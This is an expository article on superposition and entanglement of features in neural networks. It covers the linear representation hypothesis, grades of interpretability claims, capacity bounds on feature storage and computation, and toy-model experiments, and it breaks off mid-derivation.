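# Superposition and entanglement of features in neural networks, and whether networks can be said to know them

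## What superposition, entanglement and knowing mean here

In research on artificial neural networks, superposition means that a layer stores more meaningful quantities than it has dimensions. The quantities share the same numbers, but their values can still be recovered. Entanglement is a looser word for several kinds of mixing between things that should vary separately. Neither term is related to its counterpart in quantum physics. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by examining the numbers inside it. They also bear on an older question in the philosophy of mind, which is whether a system knows a fact that researchers can read from its internal state.

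### Layers, neurons and features

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, and the weights stay fixed afterward. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are the layer's activation vector, which changes with the input. A vector of m numbers marks a point in an m-dimensional space, called the activation space.

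Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps an activation vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each block reads from this vector, computes an update and adds it back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector at any depth as the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added since. Attention modules bring in information from other tokens. Feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, process each token's vector separately. They expand it into a longer list, apply the nonlinear function to each entry, and compress the result back to the original size. The entries of that longer list are the transformer's neurons. In a simpler network, a neuron is one hidden unit of a layer.

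The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and mostly reserves the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. The residual stream has no comparable axes. An engineer could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the network computes, so it makes little sense to ask what the fortieth number in the residual stream means.

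A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", whose value the network carries internally. This definition is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions without committing to any, and Barez and colleagues add the requirement that a feature causally affect behaviour. The weaker definition, without that requirement, is better when causal influence is in dispute, because it leaves that question to experiments.

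Take a layer with two neurons and two features, "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". Suppose that the French feature adds to the activation vector along the direction (1, 0) and the dog feature along (0, 1). A thoroughly French passage (strength 3) with one passing mention of a dog (strength 1) then produces

3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1).

The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the feature directions. To read a feature's value, one multiplies the activation vector by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the products. For French, this gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. A decoder is any procedure that gets feature values from an activation vector, and this is one of the simplest.

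### The linear representation hypothesis

The example assumed that features have directions at all. Stated generally, the assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write as

h(x) ≈ Σⱼ ρⱼ(x) wⱼ, with j running from 1 to d.

Here x is the input, h(x) the activation vector, ρⱼ(x) the value of feature j, wⱼ its direction and d the number of features. Only the final sum over features is linear. Computing a feature's value, such as whether raw text is French, may take as much nonlinear computation as the network can perform.

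The linear representation hypothesis is hard to pin down. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that many simply assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods. Its strong form, that networks represent all their features as directions, is false. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one kind of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric shells. Such cases can't refute the weak form, that only some features are directions, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

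Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to one model, one place in the model, one feature and one set of data. A 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues supports naming the feature exactly. They studied a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, using linear probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a named property from activations. Probes for black against white pieces scored only 62 to 75 per cent. Probes for "mine" against "yours", defined relative to the player whose turn it is, reached 99 per cent in the fourth of seven layers. If the researchers had tested only for black and white, they might have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

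What counts as the same representation is also loosely defined. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ on this point, so two teams can each confirm the hypothesis but have confirmed different claims. A phrase like "the French direction" is therefore shorthand for a local finding, or an assumption if nobody has made that finding.

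### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

In the two-neuron layer above, each neuron tracked one feature. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, French lies along (0.71, 0.71) and the dog along (−0.71, 0.71), and the same passage produces (1.41, 2.83) instead of (3, 1). A French text without a dog now changes both neurons' activations, and so does a dog in an English text. Both neurons have become polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

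Yet the two directions are still at right angles, since multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The simple decoder still returns 3 for French and 1 for the dog, apart from rounding, and rotating the space back would restore the original neurons. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this rotation to distinguish polysemanticity, which depends on the choice of axes, from superposition, which depends on the angles between feature directions and so is unaffected by rotation.

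To get superposition, the layer needs a third feature, say "mentions a date". In two dimensions, a third direction can't be at right angles to both of the others, so it must overlap with at least one of them. If it lies along (1, 0), a passage that mentions a date with strength 1, and is neither French nor about dogs, gives a reading of 0.71 for French and −0.71 for dogs. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU after the decoder would remove the negative reading, but the positive one would remain unless the decoder also subtracted a threshold. Superposition in the full sense requires both that the features overlap and that their values can be recovered to some stated accuracy. Recovery is plausible because many features are sparse, meaning they are active on only a few inputs, so features with overlapping directions are seldom active together.

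Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, and people have often conflated the two since. But polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence of superposition. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that training can produce them even when the network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. They can also result from how a network does arithmetic. The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so a network that multiplies two numbers this way will contain neurons that respond to both x and y, even though it handles only two quantities and has more dimensions than it needs. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

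### Three things called entanglement

**Mixed axes.** One branch of machine learning tries to train networks whose internal coordinates each follow one independent factor of the data, such as an object's colour or position. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) adopts a 2020 definition by Locatello and colleagues, which ties each factor to exactly one group of coordinates, so that varying the factor changes only that group. The rotated layer is entangled by this definition but not by that of *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), which requires only that the factors lie at right angles, wherever the neuron axes fall. The disagreement is about terminology, on which *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) acknowledges there is no consensus in the literature,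 but the choice of definition still determines whether a given network counts as disentangled.

**Overlapping directions.** In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) calls feature directions "entangled" when they are not at right angles, with gender and profession as the example. This causes practical problems in steering, where researchers add a direction to the activation vector to change a model's behaviour. In the three-feature layer, adding one unit of "mentions a date" also raises the French reading by 0.71. Superposition always produces this kind of entanglement, but mixed axes can occur without it.

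**Interfering mechanisms.** Here the mixing is in how the network uses its features. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the background foliage, and there may be no way to separate the two effects.

An experiment by Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, shows why mechanisms need a separate heading. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and fed them to two small language models. They then extracted features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. Most of the features tracked a single concept, which counts as disentangled by the usual correlational scores. The team then increased the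 best feature for each concept and measured what else changed.

They scored selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the unintended ones. In the smaller model, when concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the training data, the average ranged from 0.29 for two of the autoencoder designs to 0.84 for the best. Even in the best case, the side effects together outweighed the intended effect on average. Pushing two features at once gave almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features were not interacting. Each one affected several concepts further down the network. The push was five times a feature's highest normal value, and some of the side effects may come from its strength. Still, pushing a feature that looks clean evidently does not guarantee that only one concept will change.

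### Three readings of "the network knows this"

When someone says a language model knows that Kenya is in Africa, they may mean that the information is in its activations. In that case, a decoder can read "Africa" from the activation vector while the model processes a question about Kenya. They may mean that the model uses the information, so its answer would change if the information were missing. Or they may mean that the model can report the information.

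Lee and colleagues distinguish the presence of information, which they call "formation", from its "use", and stress that a successful probe establishes only formation. Establishing use requires intervening on the model. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) does this with the Kenya question. The researchers asked for the answer as a noun ("Africa"), an adjective ("African") or an invented code such as "dax". For the codes, the prompt gave each continent's code but did not say which continent Kenya is in. The researchers located the continent information inside the model, deleted it, and applied changes fitted on one answer format to another. The answers depended on this information late in the model's processing, and changes fitted on continent names also worked for adjectives, but transfer was limited with the invented codes. The researchers had found something more general than a tendency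 to produce one particular word, though it still depended on the answer format.

A model can also contain information that its outputs don't express. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a classifier using the internal computations of three language models ranked candidate answers more accurately than any score based on the models' output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40 per cent. Someone who takes knowing to mean presence will say that these models know more than they express, while someone who takes it to mean use would first want evidence that the models use the extra information.

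Reporting covers two abilities, stating a fact and stating whether one has it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) offers a sensible test for the first. A model "encodes" a fact if it reproduces it only in a context resembling its training text, and "knows" the fact if it answers correctly across a range of equivalent contexts. A model can lack the second ability altogether. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a small model trained only on Classical Chinese that gave invented historical events markedly lower probability than real ones. Its perplexity, which rises as probability falls, was 2.39 times as high for the invented events. Yet phrases such as "not known" appeared in only 3.5 per cent of its answers to questions outside its training material, compared with 8.3 per cent within it, whereas honest admissions of ignorance would be more common outside it.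 Perplexity is calculated from output probabilities, so the difference between real and invented events was present in the model's output, and was not just "internal" as the title says, but the model did not express it as a statement of doubt.

There is no agreed definition that settles which of these readings is correct. *Beyond Questions* (2026) calls the matter unsettled and relies on observable behaviour instead. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but as a definition it would rule out hidden knowledge.

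### Six grades of claim about a feature

The claim "The network represents French" can be modest or very ambitious. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, described below in plain words.

| Level | Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The activations encode the feature's value | Some decoder does better with the activation vector than a stated guess made without it |
| 2 | A stated decoder can read the value | A decoder of a named kind, for instance a linear one, recovers the value to a named accuracy |
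| 3 | Researchers have identified the direction | A method recovers the direction itself from a sample of activation vectors, leaving open only order, sign and scale |
| 4 | A reconstruction can replace the activations | Swapping the reconstructed vector for the original leaves the network's behaviour as it was |
| 5 | The network causally uses the feature | Removing or strengthening the feature changes behaviour, and does so by the claimed route |
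| 6 | The feature helps to explain the computation | An account built from features predicts the results of new interventions, inside the network and in its output |

A higher level does not necessarily include the levels below it. A decoder may also read values accurately while the underlying directions remain uncertain (level 2 without level 3), and a reconstruction may preserve behaviour without following the original computation (level 4 without level 6). A low score from a linear probe does not by itself show that the feature is absent, because a nonlinear decoder may still succeed.

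The Othello probes support a claim at level 2. The deletions in the Kenya experiment and the interventions by Mueller and colleagues aim at level 5. Mueller and colleagues also warn that a feature can affect several other concepts as well as its own. In everyday use, "knows" can mean that information is present in the activations, which corresponds to levels 1 and 2, or that the network uses it, which corresponds to level 5. It can also mean that the network can report the information. Reporting has no level of its own because the whole network produces a report, and a model may report something correctly when nobody has found the feature behind it. The scale also does not settle when an internal state counts as a representation, which is a question for philosophy.

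## Theory: how many features fit in a layer, and what can be read back

The theory of superposition starts from an idealised layer whose features, directions and statistics are all known. Under those conditions, one can prove how many features a layer of a given width can hold and which decoders can recover them. This information isn't given for a trained network, so anyone applying the results has to ask whether the network's features behave like the idealised ones.

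### The model and the formal definition

The model is the linear representation hypothesis with an equals sign. Let f be the list of d feature values for one input, and let W be a table of numbers with m rows, whose d columns are the feature directions w₁ to w_d. The activation vector is then

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

In the interesting cases m is smaller than d. (Papers differ in their letters, and several use d for the number of dimensions.) A linear decoder reads feature i along some direction vᵢ, which may or may not be wᵢ. Multiplying out gives

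vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, with the sum over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

Prieto and colleagues state the two conditions for superposition precisely, for a given set of features. Each direction must overlap with at least one other in the set, so that wᵢ·wⱼ is not zero. And a single decoder must recover every feature in the set with R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance and

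R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature).

An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the average. Prieto and colleagues call a feature's superposition linear if a linear decoder reaches the tolerance for that feature, and non-linear if only a non-linear decoder does.

The overlap condition rules out the rotated layer from the previous section, whose directions stayed at right angles, and the recovery condition rules out directions so crowded that the values are lost. But neither depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose French lies along (1, 0) and the dog feature along (1, 1). The two overlap, yet reading French along (1, −1) and the dog along (0, 1) recovers both exactly. By the definition they are in superposition, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features. Shi and colleagues therefore also count the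 recoverable features per dimension, and only a count above one means that the layer holds more features than dimensions.

In this example French has two directions, one for adding it to the layer and one for reading it with a decoder. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that a layer can have each feature's two directions nearly at right angles, while the directions for adding different features nearly coincide. This is possible because accurate reading only requires each reading direction to be nearly at right angles to the directions for adding the *other* features. The construction uses long vectors, and the effect disappears if all the vectors have a length close to 1. Still, "the French direction" could mean either the direction for steering or the one for reading, so it is ambiguous unless the use is specified.

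### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that Shi and colleagues work through has a single number for two features. Let French add 1 to it and the dog feature subtract 1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), independently of the other, with probability p. The decoder returns ReLU(h) for French and ReLU(−h) for the dog. At p = 0.05 the four possible inputs look like this:

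| French | Dog | h | Probability | Decoder's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9025 | correct |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0475 | correct |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.0475 | correct |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0025 | both absent, which is wrong |

The decoder fails only when both features are present, so the mean squared error for each feature is p², or 0.0025. The variance of each is p(1 − p), or 0.0475. Hence

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p) ≈ 0.947,

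and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add a constant. Its best R² for French is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Half of the variance of h comes from French and half from the dog, so this R² is 0.5, whatever the value of p. Making the features sparser doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the interference together.

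Whether these two features count as being in non-linear superposition depends on the tolerance the researcher picks. They do at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.05, since 0.947 is just below 0.95.

Sharing the dimension also has a lower total error than storing French perfectly and always reporting the dog as absent. With p = 0.05, the total error is 2p² = 0.005 for the shared code and p = 0.05 for the alternative. The shared code has the lower error of the two whenever p is below one half.

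So a poor linear R² doesn't show that a feature is missing, or even that a linear probe would fail as a classifier. A probe that answers "French" whenever h exceeds 0.5 is wrong only when both features are present, which happens once in 400 inputs. This error rate assumes that the features are independent, which real features often aren't. If French passages mentioned dogs more often than chance, the error would rise. If the two features always appeared together, h would always be zero and the layer would carry no information about either.

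### Three features in a plane

Now take two dimensions and three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each pair of feature directions has an overlap of −0.5. Suppose feature values are never negative, and the decoder reads each feature along its own direction and then applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the raw readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the decoder recovers all three values exactly.

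With the first two features active at strength 1, the raw readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The decoder identifies the right features but outputs half their strength. If the second feature has strength 0.4 instead, its raw reading is −0.1 and the decoder misses it. The raw readings still contain enough information to recover both strengths. A decoder that subtracts the smallest reading from all three and multiplies the results by two thirds returns exactly 1, 0.4 and 0, and it recovers the correct strengths for every input with at most two active features.

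No decoder can recover every input if all three features can be active at once. The three directions add up to zero, so an input with every feature at strength 1 gives h = (0, 0), exactly as an input with no features does. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same geometry with colours. If red, green and blue are the three directions, a dark red made of one third red lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The salmon is the dark red plus two thirds of each colour, and equal amounts of the three colours cancel. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) compares such failures to aliasing in other fields, where different signals produce the same measurements.

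Small networks learn this triangle in training, as the next section describes. In a large trained network, the collision matters only if inputs activate the combinations of features that collide, and we can't tell from the geometry alone whether they do.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

Three directions in a plane must overlap, and a similar argument works for any number of directions. We assume each direction wᵢ has length 1 and put the overlaps in a square table G, with wᵢ·wⱼ in row i and column j.

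1. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to d. This sum is also the sum of the eigenvalues of G, the factors by which G stretches space along its own axes.
2. The directions live in m dimensions, so at most m of the eigenvalues differ from zero.
3. If m numbers add up to d, the sum of their squares is smallest when all of them equal d/m. That minimum is m × (d/m)² = d²/m.
4. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries of G. The diagonal contributes d to it.

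What remains is the total squared overlap between different directions, which is at least

d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. If the directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each one has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with overlap 0.309, and two more at 144 degrees, with overlap −0.809. The squares of these overlaps are 0.095 and 0.655, so the squared overlaps sum to 2 × (0.095 + 0.655) = 1.5 for each direction and 7.5 for all five, which exactly meets the bound.

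Spreading the minimum total evenly over all d(d − 1) ordered pairs gives the Welch bound. At least one pair must have an overlap, ignoring its sign, of

√((d − m)/(m(d − 1))).

The triangle meets this bound exactly, at 0.5. The pentagon doesn't, because its worst overlap is 0.81 and its bound is 0.61. Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain that an arrangement can meet the bound only if it keeps the total at its minimum and makes every overlap equally large.

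The bound is very weak in high dimensions. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.016, which doesn't rule out every pair being within one degree of a right angle. It also doesn't measure how much harm overlap does, which depends on which features are active together and how later layers read them.

Shi and colleagues calculate that harm for linear decoders. If d features in m dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear decoder leaves at least (d − m)/d of their variance unexplained, so its average R² is at most m/d. This limit is 0.5 for two features in one dimension, as found above, and about 0.004 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

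Linear reading can still work when R² is low, because R² is a harsh measure for rare features. If 32 of a million features are active on a typical input, each one is active about once in 31,000 inputs and has a variance of about 0.00003. A constant background of interference of size 0.1 has a mean square of 0.01, which is about 300 times larger, so R² is very low. A threshold at 0.5 would still ignore all of that interference. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether linear decoders work arises because some papers measure R² and others measure whether a threshold identifies the active features.

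Correlation between features also changes the calculation. Prieto and colleagues show that if the d features vary together in only m independent ways, a linear decoder can recover all of them exactly. The overlaps between their directions then carry useful information. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same texts, so if their directions overlap, a reading of one supports the other. Real text meets this condition only approximately, and the overlap helps only when features appear in familiar combinations. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a phrase where it would fail. *Spectral Superposition*, a 2026 paper by Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, distinguishes two reasons features may share dimensions. Marine biology and abstract algebra may share them only because the two topics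 rarely appear together, whereas the days of the week may share them because their order matters. Separating the directions would reduce interference in the first case but discard information in the second.

### Why there are so many nearly orthogonal directions

A space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at exact right angles. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number grows exponentially with m. Garg and colleagues prove this by picking the directions at random.

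Fill each direction with m numbers, each of them +1/√m or −1/√m according to a coin toss. Every direction then has length exactly 1. The overlap between two of them is the average of m random signs, and most of the signs cancel. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far such an average strays from zero:

probability that an overlap exceeds μ ≤ 2 exp(−mμ²/2).

There are fewer than d²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair's overlap exceeds μ is below d² exp(−mμ²/2). Because the width m is in the exponent and d is only squared, a modest increase in width allows an enormous increase in the number of directions. With about 6,400 dimensions, a million directions have a 99 per cent chance of keeping every overlap below 0.1, and about 12,000 dimensions are enough for a trillion.

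These statements are about pairs of features, but an activation vector is the sum of all the active ones. Suppose that 32 features are active at strength 1 and that each overlaps with some inactive feature by 0.1. If all the overlaps have the same sign, the false reading for the inactive feature is 3.2, more than three times what it would be if the feature were really active at strength 1. This would be very unlikely in the random arrangement with 6,400 dimensions, where a typical overlap is about 0.0125, the signs are mixed, and the total interference is usually around 0.07. But a trained network's directions aren't random, and its features don't become active independently. The number of directions that fit in a layer is therefore a poor guide to the number of features a network can use.

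### What each decoder needs

Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that people often conflate. The first is that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, and the second is that a fixed linear map can recover the features from that vector. They then ask how wide a layer must be for the second claim to hold for every combination of k active features with values between −1 and 1, with an error below ε on every feature.

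With k features active, the interference is at most k times the largest overlap, so keeping every overlap below ε/k keeps the interference below ε. Substituting ε/k for μ in the random construction shows that a width of order k² log d is enough for a fixed ε.

Proving that no design could do much better is harder. Garg and colleagues consider the table of products vᵢ·wⱼ, which record how strongly the reader for feature i responds to feature j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that if the layer is too narrow, such a table must also have sizeable entries off the diagonal, and the same holds for every large enough subset of the features. A result from graph theory then implies that some reader responds noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly k of these features pushes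 the reading past the tolerance. The width must therefore be at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k).

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear map doesn't change how this requirement scales. Neither can reverse the ranking of two readings, so if an input without the feature gets a higher reading than an input with it, they can't correct the mistake. In the one-dimensional example, the ReLU lowered the *average* error, which doesn't require changing the ranking.

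Sparse optimisation, the decoding method used in compressed sensing, needs much less width. One version, called basis pursuit, returns the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed h. The method works out which features are active separately for each input, so it can attribute the interference to its sources. A width of order k log(d/k) is enough for exact recovery of every sparse input, provided that W roughly preserves the lengths of all sufficiently sparse lists. Random directions usually have this property. A trained network's directions would need to be checked for it, and even perfectly spread directions can cancel, as they do in the triangle.

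The linear map also looks better under a weaker guarantee. Vompa fixes a set of k active features, draws the directions at random, and requires a small error with high probability. The interference then mostly cancels, so a width of order k log d suffices. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting, the failure rate closely matched a more precise estimate once failures were rare.

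For k = 32 and d = 1,000,000, with natural logarithms and all constants ignored, the formulas give these widths:

| Decoder | Guarantee | Order of width | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination, sufficient | k² log d | 14,100 |
| One linear map | Every combination, necessary | (k²/log k) log(d/k) | 3,100 |
| One linear map | A given combination, random directions, high probability | k log d | 440 |
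| Sparse optimisation | Every combination | k log(d/k) | 330 |

The constants are large, so the values are useful for little besides comparing the rows. For an error below 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the explicit formula in Garg and colleagues gives about 264,000 dimensions for a linear map that handles every combination. Vompa's formula, without noise, gives about 4,900.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap when they fix the layer and ask how many features can be active before a ReLU decoder with a suitable bias misidentifies them. For features that switch on at random, the limit is of order m/log d. If the decoder has to succeed on every combination, the limit is only about √m, even for very regular arrangements. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the limits are roughly 300 and 64 active features, again ignoring constants.

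According to Vompa, networks typically operate in the more generous case. That is plausible, since a network doesn't have to handle every conceivable combination, but it is an assumption about how learned directions relate to the inputs. It may also fail on the unusual inputs that researchers care about most. Nobody knows d or k for a large language model, so researchers can't yet use these formulas to tell whether a particular layer is near its limit.

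A standard sparse autoencoder finds features in one linear step followed by a ReLU or another cut-off, so Vompa groups it with the linear decoders. A transformer's many layers could in principle refine an estimate of the features step by step, as sparse optimisation does. If trained transformers do this, they may use features that are packed too densely for such an autoencoder to read.

### Finding directions that nobody knows

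All the decoders above start from a known W. A researcher with a trained network has only a large sample of activation vectors, and must work out the directions and the feature values together. This problem, called identifiability, separates level 2 from level 3 on the scale in the previous section.

A set of directions can reconstruct activations perfectly without being the network's true features. The m coordinate axes reconstruct every activation vector exactly, but typically all m are needed for each vector. At the other extreme, if every activation vector in the sample gets its own direction, only one direction is needed at a time. The true features presumably lie somewhere between, with a moderately long list of directions and only a few active at once.

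*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) turns this intuition into a theorem. It compares dictionaries, meaning lists of directions, by their length and by the largest number of directions they need for any one input. A dictionary is efficient if no other dictionary does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Suppose the true dictionary never needs more than k directions for one input. Then any other efficient dictionary that explains the data perfectly needs at least 2k directions for some input. A researcher could look for this gap between the true dictionary and the nearest efficient alternative.

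The theorem assumes that the activations are exact sums of features, that the true directions are well behaved, and that the features occur in a rich enough range of combinations. The last assumption is easy to violate. If every French text in the sample also mentioned a date, at a fixed strength, a single direction for "French with a date" would fit the data as well as two separate ones and make the dictionary shorter. More data of the same kind would not show which description was correct.

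Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for recovering features, and the results on them are mixed. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Chen and colleagues that one variant recovers the true features if the activations come from a particular statistical model. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Cui and colleagues, in which the best solutions matched the true features only under stringent sparsity. Neither result establishes what an autoencoder finds in a trained language model.

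This is a difficulty for researchers more than for the network. Training adjusts the later layers to whatever directions the earlier ones use, so a feature can influence the output even if researchers can't identify its direction.

### Storing features and computing new ones

So far the layer has only had to preserve values, but a network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "is in French *and* mentions a dog". For features that are either 0 or 1, a single neuron can do this, because ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 if both x and y are 1, and 0 otherwise. The question is how many such combinations a layer can compute without a separate neuron for each.

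Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, answer it by counting. They consider a single network design that can compute any ordered list of d′ such pairs, given the right weights. Different lists require different weights, so the weights must hold enough bits to tell all the lists apart. There are at least d′! = d′ × (d′ − 1) × … × 1 lists, which takes roughly d′ log d′ bits, or about 18 million bits for a million pairs. A network with a fixed number of layers, each with an m-by-m table of weights and a fixed number of bits per weight, has a number of bits proportional to m². So m must be at least of order √(d′ log d′), which means a layer of width m can compute at most about m²/log m new features. For a width of 4,096, this is about two million, ignoring constants. The number of features the same layer could merely store, with two active at a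 time, grows exponentially with the width.

The bound holds for any activation function, requires only two active features per input, and still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction, below one half, of a specified set of test inputs. It is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. Its main limitation is that it applies to a design that must be able to compute *any* list. Shi and colleagues point out that a network specialised for one regular list can be much smaller. To apply the bound to a language model, one would have to argue that the features the model computes are about as irregular as an arbitrary list. This may be true, but it hasn't been proven.

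Adler and Shavit also show that the limit is nearly attainable, with a construction that needs a width of order √d′ log d′ and keeps both inputs and outputs in superposition. In its simplest part, each pair gets its own random group of neurons, and both inputs of the pair feed into that group. With a bias of −1, the group responds only when both inputs are active. The groups overlap, so other pairs leak in slightly, and a further step averages over each group and removes the leakage before it can build up. The results are exact, so any number of these blocks can be chained together. But the required width grows quickly with the number of active features. Allowing k active features instead of two multiplies the width by a factor of order k × 2ᵏ × log d, which for k = 32 is more than a hundred billion. The construction proves that exact computation in superposition is possible, but a network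 with dozens of active features can't be using it.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, address the different task of computing all the pairs at once. For 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, again with a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. One can tell whether a particular pair is active by averaging all the neurons that read both features. Other active features sometimes activate the same neurons, but averaging keeps this error small if few features are active at a time.

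The width has to grow only as a power of log d when the input features arrive separately, but roughly as √d when they arrive in superposition. (The abstract gives d to the power 2/3, which is the figure the paper's theorem for deep circuits needs.) There are about d²/2 pairs, but a width of √d doesn't break Adler and Shavit's limit. Their counting argument doesn't apply here because the task is always the same, so the weights don't have to record which pairs somebody chose.

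These results apply as d grows without limit, and they guarantee little at realistic sizes. The first includes a factor of log d to the eighth power, and Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. The proofs also assume that features are strictly on or off and that a small, fixed number of them are active. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

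The work of Hänni and colleagues suggests looking for error correction in trained networks. Small reading errors grow if they pass from layer to layer, so deep computation in superposition needs layers that reduce them. In a network with such layers, small changes to the activations should hardly affect the output. A 2023 study by Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus where this holds in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction.

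They also prove that a network's neurons can carry these combinations without any training. If a layer is wide enough and its weights are random, a linear map can read every pairwise combination from it with a small error, as long as few input features are active. A probe could thus detect "is in French and mentions a dog" in a layer that was never trained to combine the two features, even if no later layer uses the combination. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Marks found in 2024 that probes on language models could detect arbitrary logical combinations of features. They add that the model may also never use some of the features that sparse autoencoders find.

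## Experiments on small trained networks with known features

In theory, a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, but only experiments can show whether training produces one that does. Researchers usually study this in toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data. The experimenter chooses the features and builds the inputs from them, so the feature directions are the columns of the trained weight matrix W, and anyone can check a claim about them.

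### Compressing and recovering a list of features

The standard toy model comes from the 2022 work of Elhage and colleagues, who knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network. Each input is a list f of d feature values. A value is zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions as h = Wf and then tries to reconstruct it:

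f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

Here Wᵀ reads each feature along the same direction that W used to store it, and b holds one adjustable constant per feature. A slightly negative constant works as a threshold that removes weak interference. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much errors on feature i count.

Elhage and colleagues varied the features' importance and sparsity. In one experiment, the network had to fit 20 features into five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen at every sparsity level. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored extra ones by pointing pairs of features in opposite directions, starting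 with the less important features, and it moved to other arrangements as sparsity increased further.

The ReLU removes the negative interference between opposite features, as in the one-dimensional example of the previous section. Without it, all of that interference adds to the loss, and storing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss.

With importance added, the same example shows when each outcome is best. Suppose each of the two features is active with probability p, now with a random value between 0 and 1, their importances are 1 and I, and there is no b. Averaging the squared errors gives:

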